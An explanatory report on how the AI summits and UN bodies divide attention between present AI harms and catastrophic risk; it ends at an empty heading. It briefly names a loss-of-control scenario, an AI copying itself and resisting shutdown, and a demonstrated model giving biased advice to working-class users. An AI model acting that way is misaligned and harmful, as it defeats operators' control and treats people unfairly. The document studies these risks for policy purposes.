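# Present harms and catastrophic risk at the AI summits and the United Nations

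## What are the two agendas, and where do governments discuss them?

Since 2023, governments have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence in two series of international meetings. The first began with a summit at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The second is at the United Nations, where the Secretary-General convened a body of expert advisers and the General Assembly later created a scientific panel and a yearly conference. The organisers of all these meetings have had to divide a short programme between harms that AI already causes and disasters that it might one day cause, and people disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how much of the programme each should get.

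### The two agendas

The present-harm agenda prioritizes the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, unfair automated decisions and damage to workers. For example, an employer's software for sorting job applications might rank Black applicants below white applicants with the same record, or a man might use an image generator to make pornography of a colleague. Both kinds of harm already occur. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts hiring, health and speech recognition among the areas with documented harm to Black communities, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, list deepfake pornography among AI's immediate dangers.

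The catastrophe agenda prioritizes possible large-scale disasters from advanced AI. Misuse could cause such a disaster if, for example, a chatbot helped someone with little laboratory training make a dangerous virus. Humans could also lose control of an AI system, which might copy itself to other computers and keep pursuing its goal after its operators tried to shut it down.

Each agenda is rooted in a field of research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace concern with present harms to "AI ethics", a field that draws on critical theory and the social study of technology to examine whose interests a system serves. They trace concern with catastrophe to "AI safety", which began with philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and later became a technical programme for keeping AI systems under control. The catastrophe agenda has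 also had powerful supporters outside universities. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses at length, the editors of *Nature* answered that people should stop talking about a future doomsday while AI poses risks today.

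The labels "ethics" and "safety" are only a rough guide to what people study. Among 2,182 papers in AI safety, *Whose Safety?* found just 28 on catastrophic risk, or 1.3%, and none that named Black communities. Most of the rest described a model's behavior, such as how it responds to attacks, without identifying who might be harmed. The 1.3% figure may be too low, because a paper on bypassing a chatbot's safeguards can help prevent a biological attack without mentioning one. Still, funding "AI safety" does not by itself commit a government to the catastrophe agenda. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not sharply separate catastrophic harms from other harms.

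Many people hold both concerns. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Yet they classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed. Their method was generous, since it sorted papers by keywords, and a few words from the other camp's vocabulary were enough to make an author "mixed".

A survey of expert opinion gives firmer evidence. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including discrimination and AI-enabled weapons, over three rounds in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. If organisations carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming practical countermeasures, they still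 put it above 10% for five risks, which included inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths, so a risk could reach the top of the scale through financial losses alone. Even so, the experts did not treat harm to workers as minor compared with risks such as weapons and cyberattacks.

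Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces concern about present harms, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which stayed higher than their concern about catastrophe throughout. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the effect did not reappear when the researchers repeated the test. The experiments measured only public concern, but at a two-day summit or within a ministry's budget, time or money spent on one concern may well leave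 less for the other.

### General-purpose AI and frontier AI

Much of what a meeting covers depends on two technical terms, general-purpose AI and frontier AI. General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a program that only scores loan applications is AI for a single task. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one today. Some writers prefer the term "advanced AI". *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any system, including specialised ones, that matches or exceeds the most powerful systems of the day.

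These definitions have political consequences. The software that ranks job applicants or stops a family's benefits is often old and narrow, so a host who restricts a meeting to frontier AI leaves out many of the systems that do harm now, whether or not the host means to take a side.

### Summits and UN processes

The host government of each summit picks the theme, invites other governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, and steers the drafting of a declaration that governments may choose to sign. No permanent secretariat carries the work from one summit to the next. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues described the series as improvised and wanted three successive hosts to plan together. But they also credited the loose format with bringing in heads of government, which made company bosses pay attention, and with getting leading AI companies to make voluntary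 promises about how they would manage risk. Governments can also use a summit to commission work, as the states at Bletchley did when they asked for a regular review of the scientific evidence. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) published the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than a hundred other experts.

The drawback of this freedom is that the subject can change with the host. It had changed even before the first summit met. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that Britain hold a global summit on the ethical use of AI. The same committee thought the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. When Britain held a summit five years later, the government called it the AI Safety Summit and focused it on frontier AI. By 2026 a third concern had taken priority.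 Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift at New Delhi towards the spread of AI and economic development. This is the growth and access agenda, the priority governments give to investment in AI, its adoption, and wider access to it, above all for poorer countries.

At the UN, the membership is fixed and the mandate comes from the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, whether or not it has an AI industry. The main text is the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as Resolution 79/325, which was adopted without a vote. The resolution created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) has 40 experts who serve for three years and write an annual report on the evidence. The Assembly wanted that report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts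 may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs then write a summary. The Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies, which removes part of both the catastrophe agenda and the present-harm agenda.

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page states that "for the first time, every country has a seat" in talks on AI. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the first meeting. Having so many participants slows agreement, and Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs' finding that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

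The UN's earlier advisory body worked differently because the Secretary-General convened it himself. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, served in a personal capacity. They could make whatever recommendations they liked without any government's agreement.

Neither a summit nor a UN meeting can bind a company or a state without further law. A General Assembly resolution can set up a UN body and assign work to UN officials, but it cannot make a government regulate its AI companies. A summit declaration is a statement of intent. At the New Delhi summit, an American official repeated that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the declaration. Brookings points out that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks.

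A promise becomes a legal duty only when a legislature passes a law or states ratify a treaty. The European Union has partly done this. Velasco and colleagues note that its code of practice for general-purpose AI builds on the summit commitments, and the EU's AI Act backs the code. Britain, which hosted the first summit, had passed no comparable law on the development of frontier AI when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, although a new government had promised one in 2024.

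### Timeline

The two series have run side by side from the start. The UN advisory body began work a few days before the Bletchley summit, and the 2027 summit and UN meeting will be seven weeks apart. Geneva appears twice in the table because the UN held its first Global Dialogue there in July 2026 and Switzerland will host the next summit there in June 2027. The summit dates are from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

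| Date | Event | Series | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | UN advisory body | UN | The Secretary-General convenes 39 experts, who publish their final report in September 2024 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | Summit | Governments hold the first summit, on the safety of frontier AI |
| May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | Summit | AI companies sign voluntary safety commitments |
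| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN | Member states agree to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue |
| February 2025 | Paris, France | Summit | The host adds subjects such as work and culture |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | UN | The General Assembly sets the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| February 2026 | New Delhi, India | Summit | The host puts development and adoption first |
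| July 2026 | Preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel | UN | The 40 experts release their first findings |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | UN | Governments and others meet under the new mandate |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | UN | Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit, Switzerland | Summit | Switzerland will host the fifth summit |

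The second Dialogue has a harder task than the first. Its co-chairs must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The General Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms.

### Three tests of reconciliation

Organisers of both series like to say that they take every risk seriously. Three tests help to judge whether a forum has in fact reconciled the two agendas:

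1. Texts: its declarations and reports cover both present harms and possible catastrophes.
2. People: those who speak for each concern take part, and can affect the outcome.
3. Consequences: public bodies, money or duties follow for both.

The test of texts is the easiest to pass, because a single sentence can mention both agendas. For example, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a UN News preview of the first Dialogue that appeared on Global Issues, asks whether AI can benefit everyone "safely, fairly and without causing" catastrophic harm.

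A varied guest list is not enough to meet the test of people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes "compartmentalised coexistence", in which two groups share a venue but talk past each other. Each has its own panel and states its own priorities, and nobody asks what to do when those priorities compete. The paper acknowledges that this arrangement can hold a broad coalition together. It also lets people use the other side's language as cover while changing nothing in their own plans. Research offers few models of anything better. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort more than 3,500 papers from the two fields, and it found that 95% did not engage with the tension between them at all. Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to connect the two.

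The test of consequences depends on what governments and companies do in the months after the meeting, because the forum cannot compel them. A new institute, a budget line or a law counts. A company's public promise also counts as a duty, though a weak one unless somebody checks whether the company keeps it.

Suppose a country called Norland hosts a summit. The declaration has one paragraph on faulty software that cuts off people's welfare payments and another on AI-designed viruses. A trade unionist speaks in the morning and the head of an AI company in the afternoon. Within a year, Norland has opened an institute with 60 staff to test whether frontier models can help people make biological weapons, and three companies have agreed to hand over their models before release. The welfare ministry still uses the same software, with no new money to audit it, and claimants who lose payments by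 mistake have no new right of appeal. Norland passes the test of texts because its declaration covers both dangers. Whether it passes the test of people depends on whether the unionist had any say in the declaration. It fails the test of consequences because only the danger from viruses led to an institute and company promises.

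## Did the Bletchley Park summit ignore present harms?

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Trade unions, human rights groups and many researchers accused the government of focusing on remote disasters and neglecting people already harmed by AI. The organisers replied that they had also discussed bias and other present harms. Participants did discuss present harms, and governments mentioned them in the summit's declaration, but almost every new step they agreed on concerned frontier AI.

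### How the government chose the subject

In May 2023 the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Ritchie and colleagues write that the group discussed the risk that AI might pose to humanity's survival and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defines AI safety broadly as preventing or reducing any harm from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether it affects one person or the whole world. That definition would cover a family that loses its benefits because of faulty software. But the document limits the summit to frontier AI and a few specialised systems that might have dangerous abilities, and to two kinds of risk from them, misuse and loss of control.

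The government gave two reasons for leaving misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to others. The first was that frontier models were improving so fast that countries urgently needed to discuss the new dangers together. The second was that other bodies were already working on the wider problems, including the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The government itself had published a white paper on AI regulation in March.

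Sunak defended the choice in a speech on 26 October, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. He said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be very serious if it materialised. He added that only the companies building the models were testing them. His argument about existential risk is the same as the one for fire insurance, where a small chance of an enormous loss justifies some effort now. The argument is stronger when nobody else is making the effort, and no earlier international meeting had made AI safety its main subject.

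Leaving present harms to other forums is reasonable only if those forums can deal with them, and there were reasons to doubt that they could. Ritchie and colleagues describe a domestic policy of relying on existing regulators, who had been asked to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new rules. David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International wrote in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* that Britain and the United States were pushing to exclude private companies from the treaty. Amnesty was campaigning for a strong treaty, so it was not a neutral source. But if its account is right, Britain was referring present harms to a forum whose powers it was trying to limit.

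### The objections of unions, campaigners and researchers

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. Three British groups coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions; and the Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the main American and European union federations among the signatories. One signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly.

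On 1 November a smaller group of seven organisations and five individual experts attending the summit criticised it in a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Between them, the letter and the communique made three complaints, about the summit's subject, its guest list and the influence of large companies.

The letter's signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks. Their examples of present harm, in the full text the TUC published, include a worker fired by an algorithm, a borrower unfairly profiled by a lender based on postcode, and police forces using discredited software to predict crime. The attendees who signed the communique were more specific about remedies. They pointed to a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security failures, and wanted governments to enforce existing laws first,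 then introduce compulsory independent testing, legal liability when a system does damage, and powers for regulators to punish companies.

Both groups thought that work on present harms was the best preparation for future dangers. The communique's signatories warned that society "will be underprepared for the problems of tomorrow" without laws and institutions to handle today's. The argument is persuasive for general powers, because a regulator with the right to inspect a company's hiring software, and staff who understand it, is better placed to inspect a frontier model later. It is weaker for specialised work, because an inspector who has spent years on biased loan decisions still cannot tell whether a chatbot's advice would help someone grow a virus.

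Critics of the guest list complained that the people most affected by AI had little or no part in the meeting. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had yet to get "a seat at the table". The communique's signatories acknowledged that they were a small and unrepresentative group, and asked governments to include more people from outside rich countries.

The third complaint was that the companies building frontier systems were also shaping the rules for them. This is independent of the other two complaints, since software makers could dominate a summit on biased hiring software and trade unionists could fill one on loss of control. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought that widening the subject might not help. She told Scientific American, in *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, that companies had been suspiciously willing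 to sign up to talk of risks. She wanted governments to start from people's rights and ask how to protect them, instead of listing what a technology might do badly. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended the summit and signed the communique, made the related point that the main discussions left out data labellers, who sort and tag the material from which AI systems learn.

### Kamala Harris and the word "existential"

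US Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which people call existential because they could endanger humanity, and agreed that they demanded global action. If a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, she then asked, is that not existential for him? She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy in which people cannot tell fact from fiction.

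Harris was using "existential" in a second sense. In debates about AI, an existential risk is usually one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, whereas most of her examples were harms that wreck one person's life. Her comparison is a fair reminder that victims of present harms do not suffer any less because humanity survives. It is less useful for planning a two-day summit, because it leaves out how many people each danger could hurt and how likely it is. Harris did not rank the dangers. She asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" and treated all of it as AI safety, a label the British had reserved mainly for misuse and loss of control.

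She also announced measures on both. The United States would set up its own AI safety institute to write standards for testing models, and ten philanthropic foundations had committed an initial $200 million for purposes including protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

### What participants discussed and signed

Present harms were part of the preparations for the summit, despite its official scope. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) describes 24 events at which people raised bias, deepfakes, fraud and the loss of creative jobs. The government also circulated a discussion paper on frontier AI that covered social harms alongside misuse and loss of control.

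At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Near the beginning, they noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the issues that needed attention, and called them all "critically important". So the governments did not ignore present harms in the Declaration, but the passage is very general, and the text does not contain the words "discrimination", "surveillance" or "workers".

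The governments also promised much less on these issues than on frontier AI. On human rights, bias and the other issues, they welcomed the efforts of other forums and affirmed that the work was urgent. On frontier AI, they set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies in response, with safety tests and more expertise inside government. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The only promise that clearly covered both concerns was to cooperate through existing forums on "the broad range of risks posed by AI".

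Nolan and Maryam called the human rights passage "mere lip service" because it did not mention the duties that states already have under international human rights law. The omission matters, since those duties are legally binding and the Declaration is not. But its promises on frontier AI are not binding either. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that Matt Clifford, the technology investor who prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, told MPs a week later that the Declaration was a public statement and created no formal obligations.

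The discussions were broader than the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) records eight roundtables on the first day, four of them on kinds of risk. Three of the four dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, another signatory of the communique, chaired the fourth, on the effects of frontier AI spreading through society. Her group concluded that known frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights", fairness and equality. It recommended clarifying how existing law on privacy and liability applies to AI, and testing models for their effects on society in real use. The group on loss of control was more cautious than the critics might have expected, concluding that current models posed no existential risk and that nobody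 knew whether future ones would escape human control.

Clifford told MPs that government researchers opened each roundtable with a demonstration, including one in which a language model gave less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the user was working class. This is another sign that bias was on the programme. It also shows why the official scope was hard to keep to, since a model that might help a terrorist can also steer a teenager away from university. Clifford accepted that bias was a safety risk, but said that the summit had focused in particular on catastrophic risk and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects belonged under "safety".

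Schaake's roundtable covered only frontier AI. Most of the critics' examples, such as facial recognition, predictive policing and software that fires workers, come from older or narrower systems. The summit gave some attention to the social harms of new chatbots, but much less to the systems that accounted for most of the evidence of harm by 2023.

The British government then wrote its own account, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). One section records that participants wanted governments to tackle current risks and those at the frontier with the same energy and urgency. But the government toned down the finding of Schaake's group, which had spoken of an existential threat. The summary records only a suggestion that the danger to equality, democracy and human rights might be "urgent". For action on current harms, it refers to work elsewhere,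 such as the Council of Europe's treaty and the G7's plans on disinformation.

Britain issued the roundtable notes and the summary as chair of the summit, so they don't commit any other government, and Britain stated that the notes were not its own policy either. The summary records some firmer decisions. Governments agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, several governments and companies agreed on a plan to test new models before release, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which it said would examine social harms such as bias as well as extreme risks. The most specific new commitment outside frontier safety was an £80 million programme, with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, to support responsible AI in Africa. This programme belongs mainly to the growth and access agenda.

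### Who was invited

The organisers planned for around 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused, and in the end about 150 people came. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists organisations and not individuals, so it cannot show how many people each one sent or how long they spoke. Counted by type, the list looks like this:

| Type of organisation | Number | Examples |
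|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | University of Oxford, AI Now Institute, Centre for AI Safety |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tencent, techUK |
| Governments other than Britain's | 27 | United States, China, Kenya, Brazil |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, UNESCO, Council of Europe |

Companies and their associations made up 40 of the 120 entries, a large share for one interest, but academia and civil society had more. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

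The summit's attendees included researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which all work on present harms. Others came from the Centre for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which are better known for work on advanced AI and its dangers. This mix supports the claim by Emran Mian, a senior official at the technology ministry, who told MPs that reports of a split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about existential risk had been "massively oversold".

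Mian's answer does not address the complaint about workers. The list contains no trade union, so technology workers had no representative, although their employers had techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. The list also contains no organisation of benefit claimants, migrants or data labellers. About half of the 46 entries for academia and civil society are universities, academies or research institutes, whose staff may study people harmed by AI but are not accountable to them.

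Some of the criticism was overstated. Nolan and Maryam wrote that there were no human rights groups in the room and that "civil society" meant mostly British think tanks and academics. But the list includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an official African body, and only 13 of the 46 organisations are British. More than 20 are American, though, so the two countries supplied about three-quarters of the total. Only three of the invited governments were from sub-Saharan Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digital affairs, told reporters she would welcome more people at the table and more voices from the Global South, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*.

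### How much influence the companies had

The complaint about corporate influence fits the second day better than the first. Clifford told MPs that the second day had a separate invitation list. In one session, ministers from all the countries present discussed the scientific report. In another, Sunak brought together a smaller set of governments and nine AI developers to agree on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names only governments and companies as parties to the resulting statement. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, was among the few other participants that day. She told the leaders and executives that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices" in the room (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023).

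Kak worried most that a few companies already controlled the chips, data and cloud computing needed for the largest models. A policy built around ever larger models could strengthen their position. She welcomed the move towards independent testing but called the agreement fragile, because it depended on companies choosing to act against their commercial interest. Clifford admitted that the companies could in theory abandon it the next day.

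The industry had also influenced the vocabulary. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, and in September the British government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The testing agreement partly supports his criticism, because the companies promised to let governments examine their next generation of models but not the ones that millions of people were already using.

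None of this proves that the companies wrote the agenda to suit themselves. Their chief executives had urged Sunak to hold a summit, but it produced a demand that outsiders test their products, which takes time and could delay a release. Sunak justified government testing by saying that companies should not mark their own homework, and the communique's signatories used almost the same phrase. But the critics wanted laws with penalties, while Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The companies made a non-binding promise and took on no new legal duty, a much easier result for them than the one the critics wanted.

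### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics feared that a focus on catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Scientific American that the summit's focus might distract policymakers and companies from how AI was already affecting people's rights. The editors of *Nature* had made much the same objection a few months earlier.

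Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this claim on the public in their three headline experiments, which they ran online between February and June 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant outside the control group read five headlines with short introductions on a single theme. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper style, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

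Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true of public opinion, ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms should have fallen. Instead, they rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

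One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. With the same allowance, this fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment found a slight rise, too small to distinguish from chance. But its participants were all American, while half of those in the second were British, so nobody has repeated the test on the British public, whose government hosted the summit. Hoes summed up the results carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

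These are good reasons to doubt that a few frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. But they do not show what happens inside governments, which must divide limited time and money. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, whereas a minister hears from the same advisers and company executives for months.

Government agendas can also differ from public opinion. In the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that concern rises more readily over jobs, relationships and mental health than over extinction. A summit that followed those preferences would have started with present harms. Sunak's government started with catastrophic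 risks instead, after conversations with a few company leaders. A small number of people can therefore move an official agenda towards a focus on catastrophic risks, whatever the public thinks.

A better test would compare what a government did about present harms before and after it took up catastrophic risk. The British evidence is mixed. Ritchie and colleagues report that a taskforce had received £100 million to build up national AI capability and spread the use of AI before Sunak turned it towards safety. In that case, work on catastrophic risk took resources from growth and access, not from work on discrimination or labour rights. But Computer Weekly reported that in September 2023, while officials were preparing the summit, the government quietly disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a public body that promoted responsible uses of AI. The timing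 fits the claim that catastrophic risk distracted from present harms, but Computer Weekly did not link the decision to the summit.

The United States is a counterexample. Two days before the summit began, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that dealt with discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. It also required developers of models more powerful than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, so Biden's officials had evidently managed to work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. In Britain, three months before Sunak announced a summit, the government chose in its March white paper to rely on existing regulators and hold off on specific rules for the most capable models. Its reluctance to legislate on present harms therefore came before its interest in catastrophe, so the summit cannot have caused that reluctance.

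## What did the AI Fringe and other parallel events add?

Most people who worked on AI policy in Britain were not invited to the summit at Bletchley Park. Many went instead to the AI Fringe, a week of public events from 30 October to 3 November 2023, or to smaller meetings that campaigners ran alongside it. These events spent much more time on present harms than the summit did, and one of them brought in members of the public. But they came too late to have much chance of changing what governments signed.

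### The AI Fringe

Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, organised the Fringe, according to Gina Neff's *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023), a daily record of the events around the summit. Neff runs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. AI Fringe's own report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* (2024), lists 24 partners, including Google DeepMind, Accenture, the software company Workday, the British Academy, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The list gives no sums and does not separate partners who paid from those who lent staff or speakers. AI companies clearly supported the Fringe, but their share of the cost is unknown.

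The main venue was the British Library in London, with other events in cities such as Bristol and Edinburgh. The daily themes in the table come from Smith (2023), in *AI Fringe*, and most of the speaker names come from Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023).

| Day | Theme | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 October | AI for everyone | Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary; Harriet Harman, Labour MP; Linda Bonyo, founder of Lawyers Hub |
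| Tuesday 31 October | Defining AI safety in practice | Francine Bennett, Ada Lovelace Institute; Nick Clegg, Meta; Nigel Shadbolt, computer scientist |
| Wednesday 1 November | AI, biology, people, culture and climate | Marcus Bokkerink, Competition and Markets Authority; Anna Marie Wagner, Ginkgo Bioworks |
| Thursday 2 November | Work, safety, law and democracy | Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO; Marietje Schaake, Stanford University |
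| Friday 3 November | What next for AI? | Matt Clifford, who had prepared the summit for Sunak; Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind; Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman |

### How speakers combined the two agendas

The Fringe differed most from the summit on the subject of work. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* said that job losses "barely got mentioned" at Bletchley. At the Fringe, the Institute for the Future of Work ran a full day on work on Wednesday, and more sessions on the subject followed on Thursday.

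Neff sat on one of Thursday's panels with speakers from the Institute, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers. They discussed regional differences in skills and readiness for AI. Wilson Wong of the CIPD said that people and companies were asking themselves, "Is all of this up to me?" Neff concluded that, without meaningful regulation, the risks of frontier models fall on the public. The panel therefore connected frontier AI with present harms through the ordinary problem of an employer adopting a powerful model and leaving the staff to cope. Her account does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

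Thursday's programme also had sessions on law and bias and on AI safety cultures, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023). On the same day, officials from the British regulators for competition, communications, finance and data protection explained their work on a panel announced by their joint forum, the DRCF (2023). The government was leaving most present harms to these regulators, so critics could at least hear from them in public. But holding separate sessions on bias and safety let people attend only the one they already cared about, which is close to the "compartmentalised coexistence" that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe.

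Tuesday's panel on the meaning of "AI safety" tried more deliberately to connect the two. Smith writes that its speakers discussed how older safety systems earn trust by managing a broad range of risks, "not just the most extreme".

Some advice addressed catastrophic risk better than present harms. Marc Warner heads Faculty, an AI company that was a founding partner of the AI Fringe. In Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023), he argued that narrow applications, such as software that forecasts when hospital patients will go home, are safer because they have specific goals. A narrow program is unlikely to escape human control, but it can still discriminate. Warner also wanted humans to approve a system's output before anyone relies on it. That could help with both kinds of danger if the person approving it has the time and knowledge to disagree.

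The Fringe's report, published in February 2024, has separate chapters summarising what the academic, civil society and industry groups each agreed on internally. The industry group's priorities were still surprisingly close to those of the critics. It wanted the government to put present-day impacts first while also providing for existential risks. The civil society group wanted Britain's new AI Safety Institute to study products in hospitals, government and social media, as well as frontier models in a laboratory.

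The two groups at the Fringe disagreed more about how far the state should be able to compel companies, whichever harm was at issue. Industry broadly accepted the government's plan to rely on existing regulators, provided those regulators had enough money and authority. Civil society wanted an act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information from companies and enforce their decisions.

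### The Forum, the counter-summit and the protest

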